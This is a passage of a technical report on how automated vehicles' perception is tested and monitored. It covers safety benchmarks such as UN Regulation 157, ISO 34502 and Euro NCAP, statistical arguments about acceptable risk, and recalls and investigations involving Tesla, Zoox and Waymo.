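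They also need to compare monitors at the same false alarm rate. *EvoEye* (2026) does this for complete driving systems, at rates of 1% and 5%. If a monitor made ten separate decisions a second, even a 1% rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

A monitor that uses the detector's internal signals can fail for the same reason as the detector. The team should count the detector's dangerous misses that the monitor fails to flag, using drives excluded from both training sets. The team should then run the monitor in closed-loop tests to check that correct alarms come early enough for the car to stop.

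### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

When visibility falls, the simplest response is to drive more slowly. Software can estimate visibility from the contrast of lane markings at known distances or from the range at which lidar still receives reflections. If the system can detect a pedestrian at distance $d$, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is:

$$v_{max} = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right)$$

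On a wet road with braking $a$ of 5 m/s² and a reaction time $t$ of half a second, the limits are:

| Detection distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h |
| 30 m | 54 km/h |
| 10 m | 28 km/h |

This response works only if the visibility estimate is right. An unlit road has little contrast to measure, and a dirty patch on the lens can look like an empty grey road. In 2024 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla crashes in low visibility. A car driving at 50 km/h on a fast road can also endanger the traffic behind it.

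A handover request asks the driver to take control, which takes time. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver generally has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. A handover is useful when fog is thickening, but not when the detector has missed a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. It also depends on the driver, who may be distracted or asleep.

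A driverless taxi has to stop by itself. If it stops in a live lane, another car may hit it, but it needs a working recognition system to move to the kerb. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while pulling over. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Developers therefore need to test the safe stop with the same perception errors that might trigger it.

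### Limits on where and when the car may drive

A team can remove some dangerous conditions from the operational design domain, for example by keeping a car off the road in snow. This reduces exposure to errors that nobody has managed to correct, but it makes the service unavailable on snowy days.

The car must be able to recognise each limit of its operating domain. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) recommend refining the domain step by step, from the whole system down to its components, in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*. For a camera, a general limit such as "no heavy rain" might become a maximum share of the image that water drops may cover. The car can check this limit itself, whereas Uber relied on its operator to check the weather.

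Domain limits fail when the car misjudges where it is. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a parallel road for a motorway. The limits also don't prevent missed detections in permitted conditions. For example, the car may miss a child running out between parked cars on a sunny afternoon, a situation within the domain of any city taxi.

### Warnings from other vehicles and the road

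Other vehicles and roadside equipment can report a hazard that lies beyond a bend. Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, propose using such messages only to make the car more cautious. It slows down gently and avoids unnecessary lane changes, while emergency braking still depends on its own sensors. The distance it needs to slow from $v_{max}$ to a cautious speed $v_c$ at deceleration $a$ is:

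$$d_{tr} = \frac{v_{max}^2 - v_c^2}{2a}$$

Slowing from 90 to 60 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 87 metres. If the car's own sensors detect the hazard at 75 metres, it has to start slowing about 162 metres away. Hasan and colleagues simulated a stationary obstacle on a motorway, with ten runs for each case:

| External warning | Time to collision at detection | Average braking required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 s | 3.3 m/s² |
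| Correct | 4.5 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| Obstacle 50 m closer than reported | 3.7 s | 2.0 m/s² |

The paper argues that the system is never less safe than one without warnings, because a missing warning changes nothing and a false one only causes gentle braking. The simulation didn't test missing or false warnings and included no other traffic, so it can't show what happens when a car slows to 60 km/h for no visible reason on a busy motorway.

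The design also offers little protection when the car's own detector misses an obstacle. If the car reaches the point where its sensors should detect the obstacle and they detect nothing, it treats the warning as false and returns to normal driving. The method is therefore best for hazards hidden from view. To guard against misses as well, the car would have to stay slow until it had passed the reported position, so every false warning would slow it for longer.

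### The dispute over camera-only systems

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that people drive mainly by sight on roads designed for vision, and that lidar is an unnecessary expense. He has also argued that extra sensors reduce safety, because the software has to choose between them when their readings conflict. Tesla also benefits from scale, because cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car it sells, and those cars can supply images of rare situations for training.

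Companies that combine sensors, such as the driverless taxi operator Waymo, argue that cameras, radar and lidar fail for different reasons. Lidar provides its own light and measures distance directly, and radar works in fog that obscures a camera's view. Overlapping cameras provide some redundancy if one breaks, but darkness or low sun can affect them all. In the earlier calculation, two channels that each missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000 together missed 1 in 20,000. To match that, a camera-only system would need a miss rate 20 times lower than either channel's.

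Park and colleagues' results partly support Musk's point about sensor disagreement, since adding an obscured camera to a lidar and radar system made it worse. But RAF recovered almost all of the loss, so the problem came from how the network combined the sensors. In the same study, adding lidar to one camera-radar system raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between a camera alone (35.6) and a camera with lidar (68.5).

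These gaps are good evidence that lidar helps research networks locate objects. They are weaker evidence about collisions, because the scores also penalise distance errors on objects that are no danger to the car. The networks also learned from far less data than Tesla can collect. Better training could narrow the gap in clear conditions, though it can't help a network detect a pedestrian who is invisible in the image.

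A direct experiment would use a car with cameras, radar and lidar. The company would record every time the camera system dangerously missed a person, check whether radar or lidar detected that person, and repeat the encounters in closed-loop simulation with radar and lidar switched off. It should report the results for night, glare and fog separately. Because the software would have been designed for all three sensors, the company should also train a camera-only version with equal effort.

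Comparing injury crashes of fully driverless cars on the same roads, at the same times and in the same weather would settle the question. Crash rates with a supervising driver can't, because the driver prevents some of the crashes. Evaluators would also have to count the hours when each fleet suspends service, since a camera-only fleet could have a low crash rate because it stays parked in fog. Detecting a 20% difference between two fleets would take roughly 300 injury crashes in each, so experiments on recorded encounters will probably provide useful evidence sooner.

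## Testing the whole vehicle against official safety benchmarks

Official tests assess the whole vehicle, so a pass or a fail is weaker evidence about recognition than it seems, and much weaker in some tests than in others. A missed pedestrian counts against the car only if the car then hits her or brakes too late, and a car with perfect recognition can still fail because it plans badly.

### Which collisions a car must avoid

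The UN principle that automated vehicles must not cause foreseeable and preventable injury accidents leaves two terms to define. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats them as independent and derives a different duty from each combination:

| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The car must avoid the collision | The car must reduce the harm |
| Unforeseeable | Developers collect such cases and improve the system | Insurance and other social measures deal with the harm |

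Only the first combination is part of the safety evaluation. The association uses recorded traffic to decide what is foreseeable. For a cut-in, in which a slower car moves over from the next lane, engineers collect cases with a gap of up to 100 metres. They measure the speeds, the gap and the sideways speed, then work out how often each set of values occurs. The benchmark excludes very rare sets of values, so a car that crashes under those conditions has not failed, even if a good driver would have avoided the crash.

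UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, applies this approach to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, calls it the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2022 amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The UN text has separate annexes for critical traffic scenarios, functional and operational safety, and track tests.

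The international standard ISO 34502 (2022) grew out of the Japanese framework and lists hazards in perception, decision and control. It describes them in ordinary English, so readers can disagree about what a phrase such as "forcible lane change" means. NII's *Mathematical Formulation of ISO 34502 Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) translates 24 traffic scenarios into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that change over time. Software can then check whether a recorded or simulated drive contains one of these scenarios.

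The 24 scenarios test the driving system's decisions, not its recognition. The Japanese framework also separates the two. Its traffic scenarios assume that the car can always detect the vehicles around it, and other scenarios cover perception disturbances such as glare. Passing every cut-in scenario on a clear simulated day is therefore weak evidence that the system can recognize objects in low sun.

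### The competent and careful driver in numbers

For a cut-in, the Japanese framework describes the competent and careful human driver, its yardstick for preventable collisions, with five values:

| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | Other car has moved 0.375 m sideways | Normal weaving of cars that stay in their lane |
| Judging it as dangerous | 0.4 s | 20 ordinary drivers in a simulator |
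| Delay before the car slows | 0.75 s | Japanese police and court practice |
| Build-up to full braking | 0.6 s | Emergency stops by trained drivers |
| Full braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 183 drivers with safe-driving training |

This driver only brakes, because swerving could endanger other traffic. The values come from different kinds of drivers. Ordinary drivers in the same braking experiments reached only 0.689 g. The simulator drivers took 0.8 seconds to judge their first cut-in and 0.4 seconds in the second trial, when they were expecting one. The association uses the shorter time because the longer one includes time spent noticing the cut-in, which the sideways limit already covers.

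If the other car keeps its speed, the smallest gap at which this driver avoids it is:

$$d = v_r\,(t_j+t_d+t_b) - \frac{a\,t_b^2}{6} + \frac{(v_r - a\,t_b/2)^2}{2a}$$

Here $v_r$ is the closing speed, $t_j$ the judgement time, $t_d$ the delay, $t_b$ the build-up time and $a$ the full braking. Suppose the driver is travelling at 30 km/h and a car at 10 km/h cuts in 11 metres ahead, moving sideways at 1.6 m/s. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s:

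| Phase | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the danger | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

The driver avoids the collision with 1 metre to spare, so an automated car must avoid it too.

Small changes in the assumptions could reverse that verdict. It assumes that the gap is 11 metres when the other car has already moved 0.375 metres sideways. If the gap is 11 metres when the sideways movement begins, the driver loses another 0.23 seconds, needs 11.3 metres and hits the other car at a closing speed of about 7 km/h. A delay of 1 second, the value in a World Health Organization manual that the association cites for comparison, would also make the collision unpreventable. This calculation leaves out emergency braking assistance, which the association's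 full model includes and which could make the collision preventable again in such a close case. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that the association has not disclosed the models or code behind its published boundaries, so outsiders can't easily check cases like this.

The benchmark also limits how long recognition can take. With the 11-metre gap and the same braking, an automated car must start braking within 1.3 seconds of the other car having moved 0.375 metres. If planning and the brakes take half a second, about 0.8 seconds remain for recognition, tracking and prediction. A detector would exceed this limit if it lost the other car for a full second, but not if it lost it for a tenth of a second.

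Regulation 157 includes a second driver model, which detects a developing risk earlier and brakes in proportion to it. Manufacturers can use either model as guidance, so even within this one regulation there is no single boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions.

Companies also use their own reference drivers. Waymo's, called NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. Scanlon (2026) reports a simulation of 16 conflicts in which Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the reference driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the reference driver reduced it by 84%. These are the company's own simulations, and a difference of two collisions in 16 cases is too small to establish much by itself. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the reference driver also fails in some cases, which a count of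 Waymo's four collisions alone would not show.

### Autoware against the benchmark

Autoware is open-source driving software, and operators have used customised versions of it for services on public roads. *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware*, a May 2025 press release from the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, reports a test of Autoware against the Japanese driver model. The researchers simulated cut-ins, sudden braking by the vehicle ahead, and cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped vehicle. Autoware did not consistently avoid collisions that the model's careful driver would have avoided, especially at high speed or when another vehicle moved sideways quickly.

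*Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios*, the project's web page, gives an example of each:

| Scenario | Autoware's speed | Situation | Crash reported with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 30 km/h | Car at 10 km/h enters the lane 11 m ahead | Lidar alone; camera and lidar |
| Cut-out | 50 km/h | Car ahead leaves the lane, stopped vehicle 46 m away | Lidar alone; camera and lidar |
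| Sudden braking | 20 km/h | Car 2 seconds ahead brakes at 1 g | Camera and lidar |

Autoware failed the cut-in, the case calculated above, but that verdict depends on how the gap was measured. The cut-out is much better evidence, because the careful driver would stop in about 36 metres with almost 10 metres left, and even a 1-second delay would leave 6 metres. Oddly, the researchers made the stopped vehicle appear in the simulation at the moment the car ahead began to leave the lane, because Autoware normally keeps more than a 2-second gap. The tracker therefore could not have detected the stopped vehicle earlier, and Autoware's usual gap would have left more room to stop.

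According to JAIST, motion prediction was a significant cause of the failures. Autoware often predicted slow, gradual lane changes, so it braked late when a car cut in quickly. This error occurs after recognition, because the software can only predict the movement of a car it has detected.

Recognition errors may also have contributed. Autoware generally did better with lidar alone than with camera and lidar together, and the researchers suggest that inaccurate camera detections added noise. The sudden-braking example fits this explanation, since the camera was in use during the reported crash. But the camera images came from a simulator, and a detector trained on real photographs can do worse on simulated images. The result is a reason to examine Autoware's fusion software, but it is weak evidence that the camera detector would cause crashes on a road.

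A follow-up by Tran and colleagues separates the two causes more clearly. They tested a later version of Autoware and six end-to-end driving models against oncoming cars that made a U-turn or swerved around an obstacle. They chose cases in which the careful driver model could only just avoid a collision. For example, with the test car at 20 km/h and the turning car at 10 km/h, the careful driver model avoids a collision from 16 metres but not from 15. Across all systems, 176 of 426 runs ended in a crash.

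Tran and colleagues then added a simple safeguard to Autoware. It calculated the time to collision with every object Autoware's perception software reported, and applied emergency braking if that time fell below two seconds. In the U-turn tests at 20 to 40 km/h, with the test car in the lane next to the innermost one, the car collided in 9 of 30 runs with the original software and in none with the safeguard.

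The safeguard used the same object list as the rest of Autoware, so that list must have included the turning car early enough for the vehicle to stop. The original software didn't act on it in time. Prediction or planning therefore caused these U-turn crashes, not a missed detection. The safeguard also prevented most crashes in the swerve tests, but three remained at higher speeds, and their cause is less clear.

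Another simulated test supports the same conclusion. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in a proposed driving test for automated vehicles. In a failed scenario with a vulnerable road user, it braked only when it was very close to that person.

Evaluators could settle such questions by comparing the true positions of the other road users with the object list at each moment before a crash. If the list has the other car in the right place two seconds before impact, retraining the detector will not help. *A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the JAIST tool, which records road users' true movements and Autoware's internal decisions so that engineers can check each module separately.

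### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Track tests use real sensors, so they avoid doubts about simulated images. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, found that a car could score well on a test track in daylight and do much worse on a road at night. Its 2026 tests therefore add "robustness layers" to the standard scenarios.

In a standard scenario, the manufacturer predicts the result for every combination of speed and point of impact, and the testers check a random selection. The layers then vary the conditions. Some slightly change the target's speed, starting position or heading to test whether the braking logic still works. Others test perception under conditions such as darkness, glare, rain, dirt or roadside clutter, or with a target of unusual shape or colour. Manufacturers can often cover the perception layers with data from public roads instead of a track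 test, so the rating depends most on manufacturers' evidence in the layers that matter most for recognition.

In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (2026), Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how the layers affect the sensors themselves. They fitted a saloon with a production-grade camera and a long-range radar, both of which output lists of objects. Driving robots controlled the car, and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres supplied the ground truth. The researchers compared each sensor's detection rate and its errors in position and speed with and without each layer.

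| Layer | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Far fewer detections, larger errors in distance and speed | No significant effect |
| Changed heading of the target | Fewer detections beyond 100 m, larger distance errors closer in | Larger sideways error |
| Clutter or changed target speed | No significant effect | Slightly larger distance errors in some tests |

The result for darkness matches what physics predicts, since only the camera depends on outside light. The measured detection rate may be too high, because under the matching rule as Perez and colleagues describe it, a detection 100 metres away could be up to 15 metres out of place and still count as a hit.

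Neither sensor detected crossing cars early enough for a useful comparison, because the camera's field of view was only 52 degrees wide and the car had no corner radars. This failure comes from the choice and placement of sensors, so retraining would not correct it.

Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software, a one-time cost, rather than by fitting more accurate sensors to every car. Their experiment supports this for small changes in a target's movement but not for recognition in general, because they used only car targets and left out the weather and appearance layers, which they expect to have a significant effect. They also tested only one camera and one radar.

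Euro NCAP's score rates the complete vehicle, so it doesn't show how each sensor performed. If radar detects a stopped car at night and the camera doesn't, the car may still brake and get full marks. That is a good result for the owner, but an engineer would want to know that the camera failed, because the same car may depend on it to recognise a pedestrian.

### Reflective clothing and the US braking rule

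The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by US insurers, has tested how clothing affects pedestrian detection at night. Its researchers drove three 2023 models towards an adult dummy that was crossing the road in black clothing, reflective strips or a reflective jacket. They published the results in early 2025. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. Reflective strips, which help human drivers see road workers, made the Honda and the Mazda less likely to slow down.

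The test revealed a triggering condition that few developers would have listed, because the clothing is meant to make people more visible. But a collision with the dummy doesn't identify the cause. The camera may have missed the dummy, or the software may have detected something and judged it too uncertain to brake for. The Forester uses two forward cameras and the other cars combine one camera with radar, but three models are too few to attribute the difference in results to the sensors.

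The dummy itself adds uncertainty. Perez and colleagues excluded changes of appearance from their study because developers train detectors on real people and cars, so a detector may not recognise an altered dummy. A developer who sees a result like the institute's should repeat the comparison with recorded images of real people in reflective clothing. Until then, it is safer to assume that the weakness is real, because road workers and cyclists depend on this clothing at night.

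A US government rule issued in 2024 makes automatic emergency braking compulsory in new cars. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. The speed matters most for recognition, because a car at 62 mph that reacts after half a second and brakes at 7.6 m/s² needs about 64 metres to stop, so its software has to recognise a stationary car reliably at that distance. The rule also includes tests for false alarms, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars.

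As issued, the rule will not apply to most new cars until September 2029. The main US carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, arguing that its requirements at the highest speeds are impractical with current technology and would cause unexpected braking. The requirements and the date could therefore still change.

### The evidence behind the tests

No track has room for every situation on a city street, so newer standards also ask how a company developed and checked its system. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) does this for AI in road vehicles. It adds to the standards for malfunctions and for hazards without a fault, and it asks developers to derive specific requirements for the AI, link each one to requirements for the data, and test whether the finished system meets them. Abbaspour and colleagues show what such requirements could look like for the software that checks whether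 a car is on a suitable motorway:

| Concern | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Disturbed inputs | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with a 5-metre satellite positioning error, camera noise or moderate weather |
| Equal performance | Accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or wet and dry roads |
| Uncertainty | If confidence falls below 0.80, the car alerts the driver and begins to slow within 0.1 seconds |
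| Sensor drift | The software checks the calibration of the camera and satellite positioning every 10 minutes |

An evaluator can check each of these requirements without a collision, so they provide far more information about recognition than a crash test does. But their value depends on which conditions they cover. A 2% limit on differences between wet and dry roads would not catch the gap of about 20 percentage points between children and adults in research detectors without a similar limit for age. The uncertainty requirement also depends on confidence falling when the software is wrong, which often doesn't happen in neural networks.

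UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports each safety claim with reasons and evidence. The standard lists topics the argument must cover, including machine learning and the operational design domain, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum miss rate or required number of test miles, so a company can choose tests that suit its own system, but the result depends heavily on how thoroughly the assessor looks for gaps.

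The UN's planned global rules for automated driving combine these approaches. UN working groups drafted two parallel texts, one for countries that approve a vehicle before it goes on sale and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled its vote on them for June 2026. The drafts require a company safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring after release. They cover driving on city streets, where most encounters with pedestrians take place, as well as lane keeping on motorways.

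### Why mileage alone cannot settle the matter

A simpler test would be to drive a very long way and count the crashes. The estimate of about 11 billion miles that the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association cites goes back to the American research institute RAND, which published it in 2016. It asks how far a fleet must drive to show that its death rate $\lambda_1$ is 20% below the human rate $\lambda_0$:

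$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

The estimate uses a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a fleet rate 20% lower, at 0.87. For 95% confidence, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. For an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the fleet really is that much safer, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. With these values, the test requires about 11 billion miles, which would take a hundred cars about 500 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

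The number of miles a fleet must drive depends on the safety claim being tested. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate would take about 160 million miles, which a large commercial fleet can cover. Mileage is therefore useful evidence about vehicles already on the road, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release them.

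Even a road test with enough miles would have problems. A safety driver prevents some of the crashes that the test is supposed to count. A fleet can also accumulate its miles on easy roads in good weather. If the company changes the recognition network, the earlier miles were driven by a different system. Crash counts also leave out near failures. A network that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may have an excellent record until it misses someone stepping into the road.

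### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

A team can avoid driving billions of miles by splitting the risk into parts that it can measure separately. For each type of encounter $k$, it estimates how often the encounter happens per kilometre, $e_k$, the probability that the car then has a collision, $p_k$, and the probability that the collision causes a serious injury, $s_k$. The total rate of serious injuries is:

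$$R = \sum_k e_k\,p_k\,s_k$$

In this invented example for a city taxi, the collision probabilities are upper bounds from tests:

| Encounter | Per million km | Collision probability | Serious injury probability | Serious injuries per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses by day | 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrian crosses at night | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Child runs out between parked cars | 2 | 1 in 500 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
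| Total | | | | 4.2 |

If the company and the regulator have agreed on a limit of 5 serious injuries per billion kilometres, the car passes. But children account for 38% of the injuries and less than 2% of the encounters. The team should set a separate limit for injuries to children, just as a weighted score for a detector needs separate limits for dangerous errors.

Each collision probability needs its own evidence. To support a probability of 1 in 5,000 at night, the team needs about 15,000 independent night encounters without a collision. It would take 750 million kilometres of ordinary driving to produce that many, so most have to come from simulation. The team checks the simulation's accuracy against track tests and recorded encounters. If the real collision probability for night crossings is twice the simulated one, the total rises to 6.2 and the car fails.

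The sum also leaves out encounters that nobody has thought of. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) says that, after more than ten years of road testing, Waymo's set of scenarios converges to one that is representative of its operating area. A team can test a claim like this by dividing the number of encounter types seen exactly once by the total number of encounters, which is a standard estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. If 40 types appear exactly once among 100,000 recorded encounters, that chance is about 1 in 2,500. The team can then add these unknown cases to the sum with a high assumed collision probability, instead of treating them as harmless.

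Someone still has to choose the limit. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for doing so: comparison with what the car replaces, reasonable practicability, positive risk balance, and minimum endogenous mortality, which compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. These principles can give different results. A driverless taxi that injures fewer people than human drivers do would pass a comparison with them, but it could fail on reasonable practicability if a cheap extra sensor would prevent half of the remaining injuries. A regulator or independent assessor should therefore check whether the total is below the limit and also ask which improvements the company rejected and why.

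The safety argument has to be updated when the car changes. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval before a modified AI system goes back into operation. After an update to the recognition network, the team can keep its figures for how often people cross the road and how badly a collision would injure them. But it has to establish the collision probabilities again, starting with the encounters in which the new network behaves differently from the old one.

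## Finding misperceptions after release

However thorough the tests, cars on public roads meet situations that nobody tested. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), learns of the resulting errors in several ways:

| Source | Example | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory crash reports | Tesla crashes in poor visibility | Errors that did not lead to a crash |
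| News reports and video | A Waymo taxi passing a school bus in Atlanta | Errors that nobody filmed |
| Cameras on other vehicles | School buses in Austin recording Waymo taxis | Errors anywhere else |
| A company's own monitoring | Waymo's review of school bus encounters | Errors that the software does not flag |
| Remote-assistance logs | A car asking whether it has stopped for a school bus | Errors the car made with high confidence |

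NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. If its concerns remain, it opens an engineering analysis, which is more detailed and can lead to a recall. For a driverless taxi, a recall usually means a software update. If NHTSA doubts that the update worked, it can open a recall query. Companies have to file a report on each recall, including a chronology of events, but they write these reports themselves.

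After the Tempe crash, investigators published how Uber's software classified the woman at each moment. The public documents on the cases below contain no comparable record, so a company's own description is often the only evidence of what its software recognised.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras, so it is central to the dispute over camera-only cars. When Tesla stopped using radar, it added software that detects when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warns the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility.

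NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026. It reports nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. The same day, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and listed six more recent incidents to examine.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The system therefore failed to recognize vehicles and often did not detect that its view was poor. A late warning can also be a handling error, if the software detects the poor view early but waits too long to alert the driver. NHTSA's summary does not give separate numbers for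 these failures.

Tesla began developing an update to the visibility software on 28 June 2024, one day after it filed its report on a fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, the company claimed that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the visibility update or which cars had it.

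The count of nine crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for evidence that could separate the possible causes:

| Requested from Tesla | What it could establish |
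|---|---|
| Vehicle logs, video and simulated recreations of the driver's display | Whether FSD reported the vehicle ahead and what the driver saw |
| Detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much room the car had to stop |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data | Whether Tesla's tests could have revealed the weakness |
| Correct alarms, false alarms and misses of the visibility software | How many poor views it overlooks at its chosen threshold |
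| Time from the first obscured view to recognition and to the alert | Whether a late alert came from late recognition |
| Reasons for changing the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing its chime in 2024 | Whether Tesla checked that drivers would still notice it |

NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. A higher alarm threshold would have both effects. The agency also quotes public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe this are less likely to be ready when a warning comes late.

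These are questions, not findings, and Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer them. Public documents available by December 2026 did not make clear whether it had answered in full or whether a recall would follow.

### Zoox in heavy smoke

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, has issued two recalls that involve recognition. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a clear recognition failure, in which a car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and start moving.

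The second case is less clear. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty taxi encountered heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid a fire scene that firefighters had not marked off with cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt.

Zoox describes the defect as software that may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke, which covers both recognition and handling. The hard braking suggests that the car eventually detected something, but the report does not identify what it detected or when, and the space for the cause is blank.

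Zoox reviewed its data and found no similar event. It tightened its measures for avoiding active fires and updated the software on all 105 affected vehicles by 15 July. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported the recall two days later. Zoox's recall report contains no test results, so outsiders can't judge how much smoke the updated software can recognise.

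### NHTSA's position on emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, shortly before Zoox filed its recall, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about driverless cars that interfere with emergency services. In the letter, NHTSA says emergency scenes are not "rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and calls the inability to detect them and respond properly a "functional insufficiency", a term also used in ISO 21448.

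Self-driving cars have failed to recognise and respond to things including flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, according to an NHTSA letter described in CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says*. Other cars blocked ambulances and firefighters. NHTSA named no companies or incidents, and planned to meet developers by the end of July.

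NHTSA is right about how common these scenes are. School Transportation News reported that Waymo's fleet was already driving about 2 million miles a week in 2025. A fleet of that size will come across emergency scenes regularly, even though one car may go years without coming across a fire. Developers can't simply exclude these scenes from the operational design domain, because a fire can start on any street.

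However, the letter does not separate recognition problems from handling problems. A car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it but found no way to move aside. Developers need to know which happened before they can correct the problem.

### Waymo on flooded roads and in construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

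More training images of floods might not have helped, because the software had detected the water but responded to it wrongly. But the report does not give the software's depth estimate. If the software mistook deep water for shallow water, the error was partly in recognition.

On the same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. This interim measure covered all 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA required it to describe that remedy in an amended report. By December, it was unclear from the public record whether Waymo had completed it.

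Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents behind the construction-zone recall. One group occurred in April 2026, when six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs.

Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Outsiders can't tell from this explanation how many of the seven cars recognised the zone.

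Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began updating the software on 16 June. The update improves the recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a useful safeguard here because it does not depend on a definite identification. Waymo resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and by 29 June all vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

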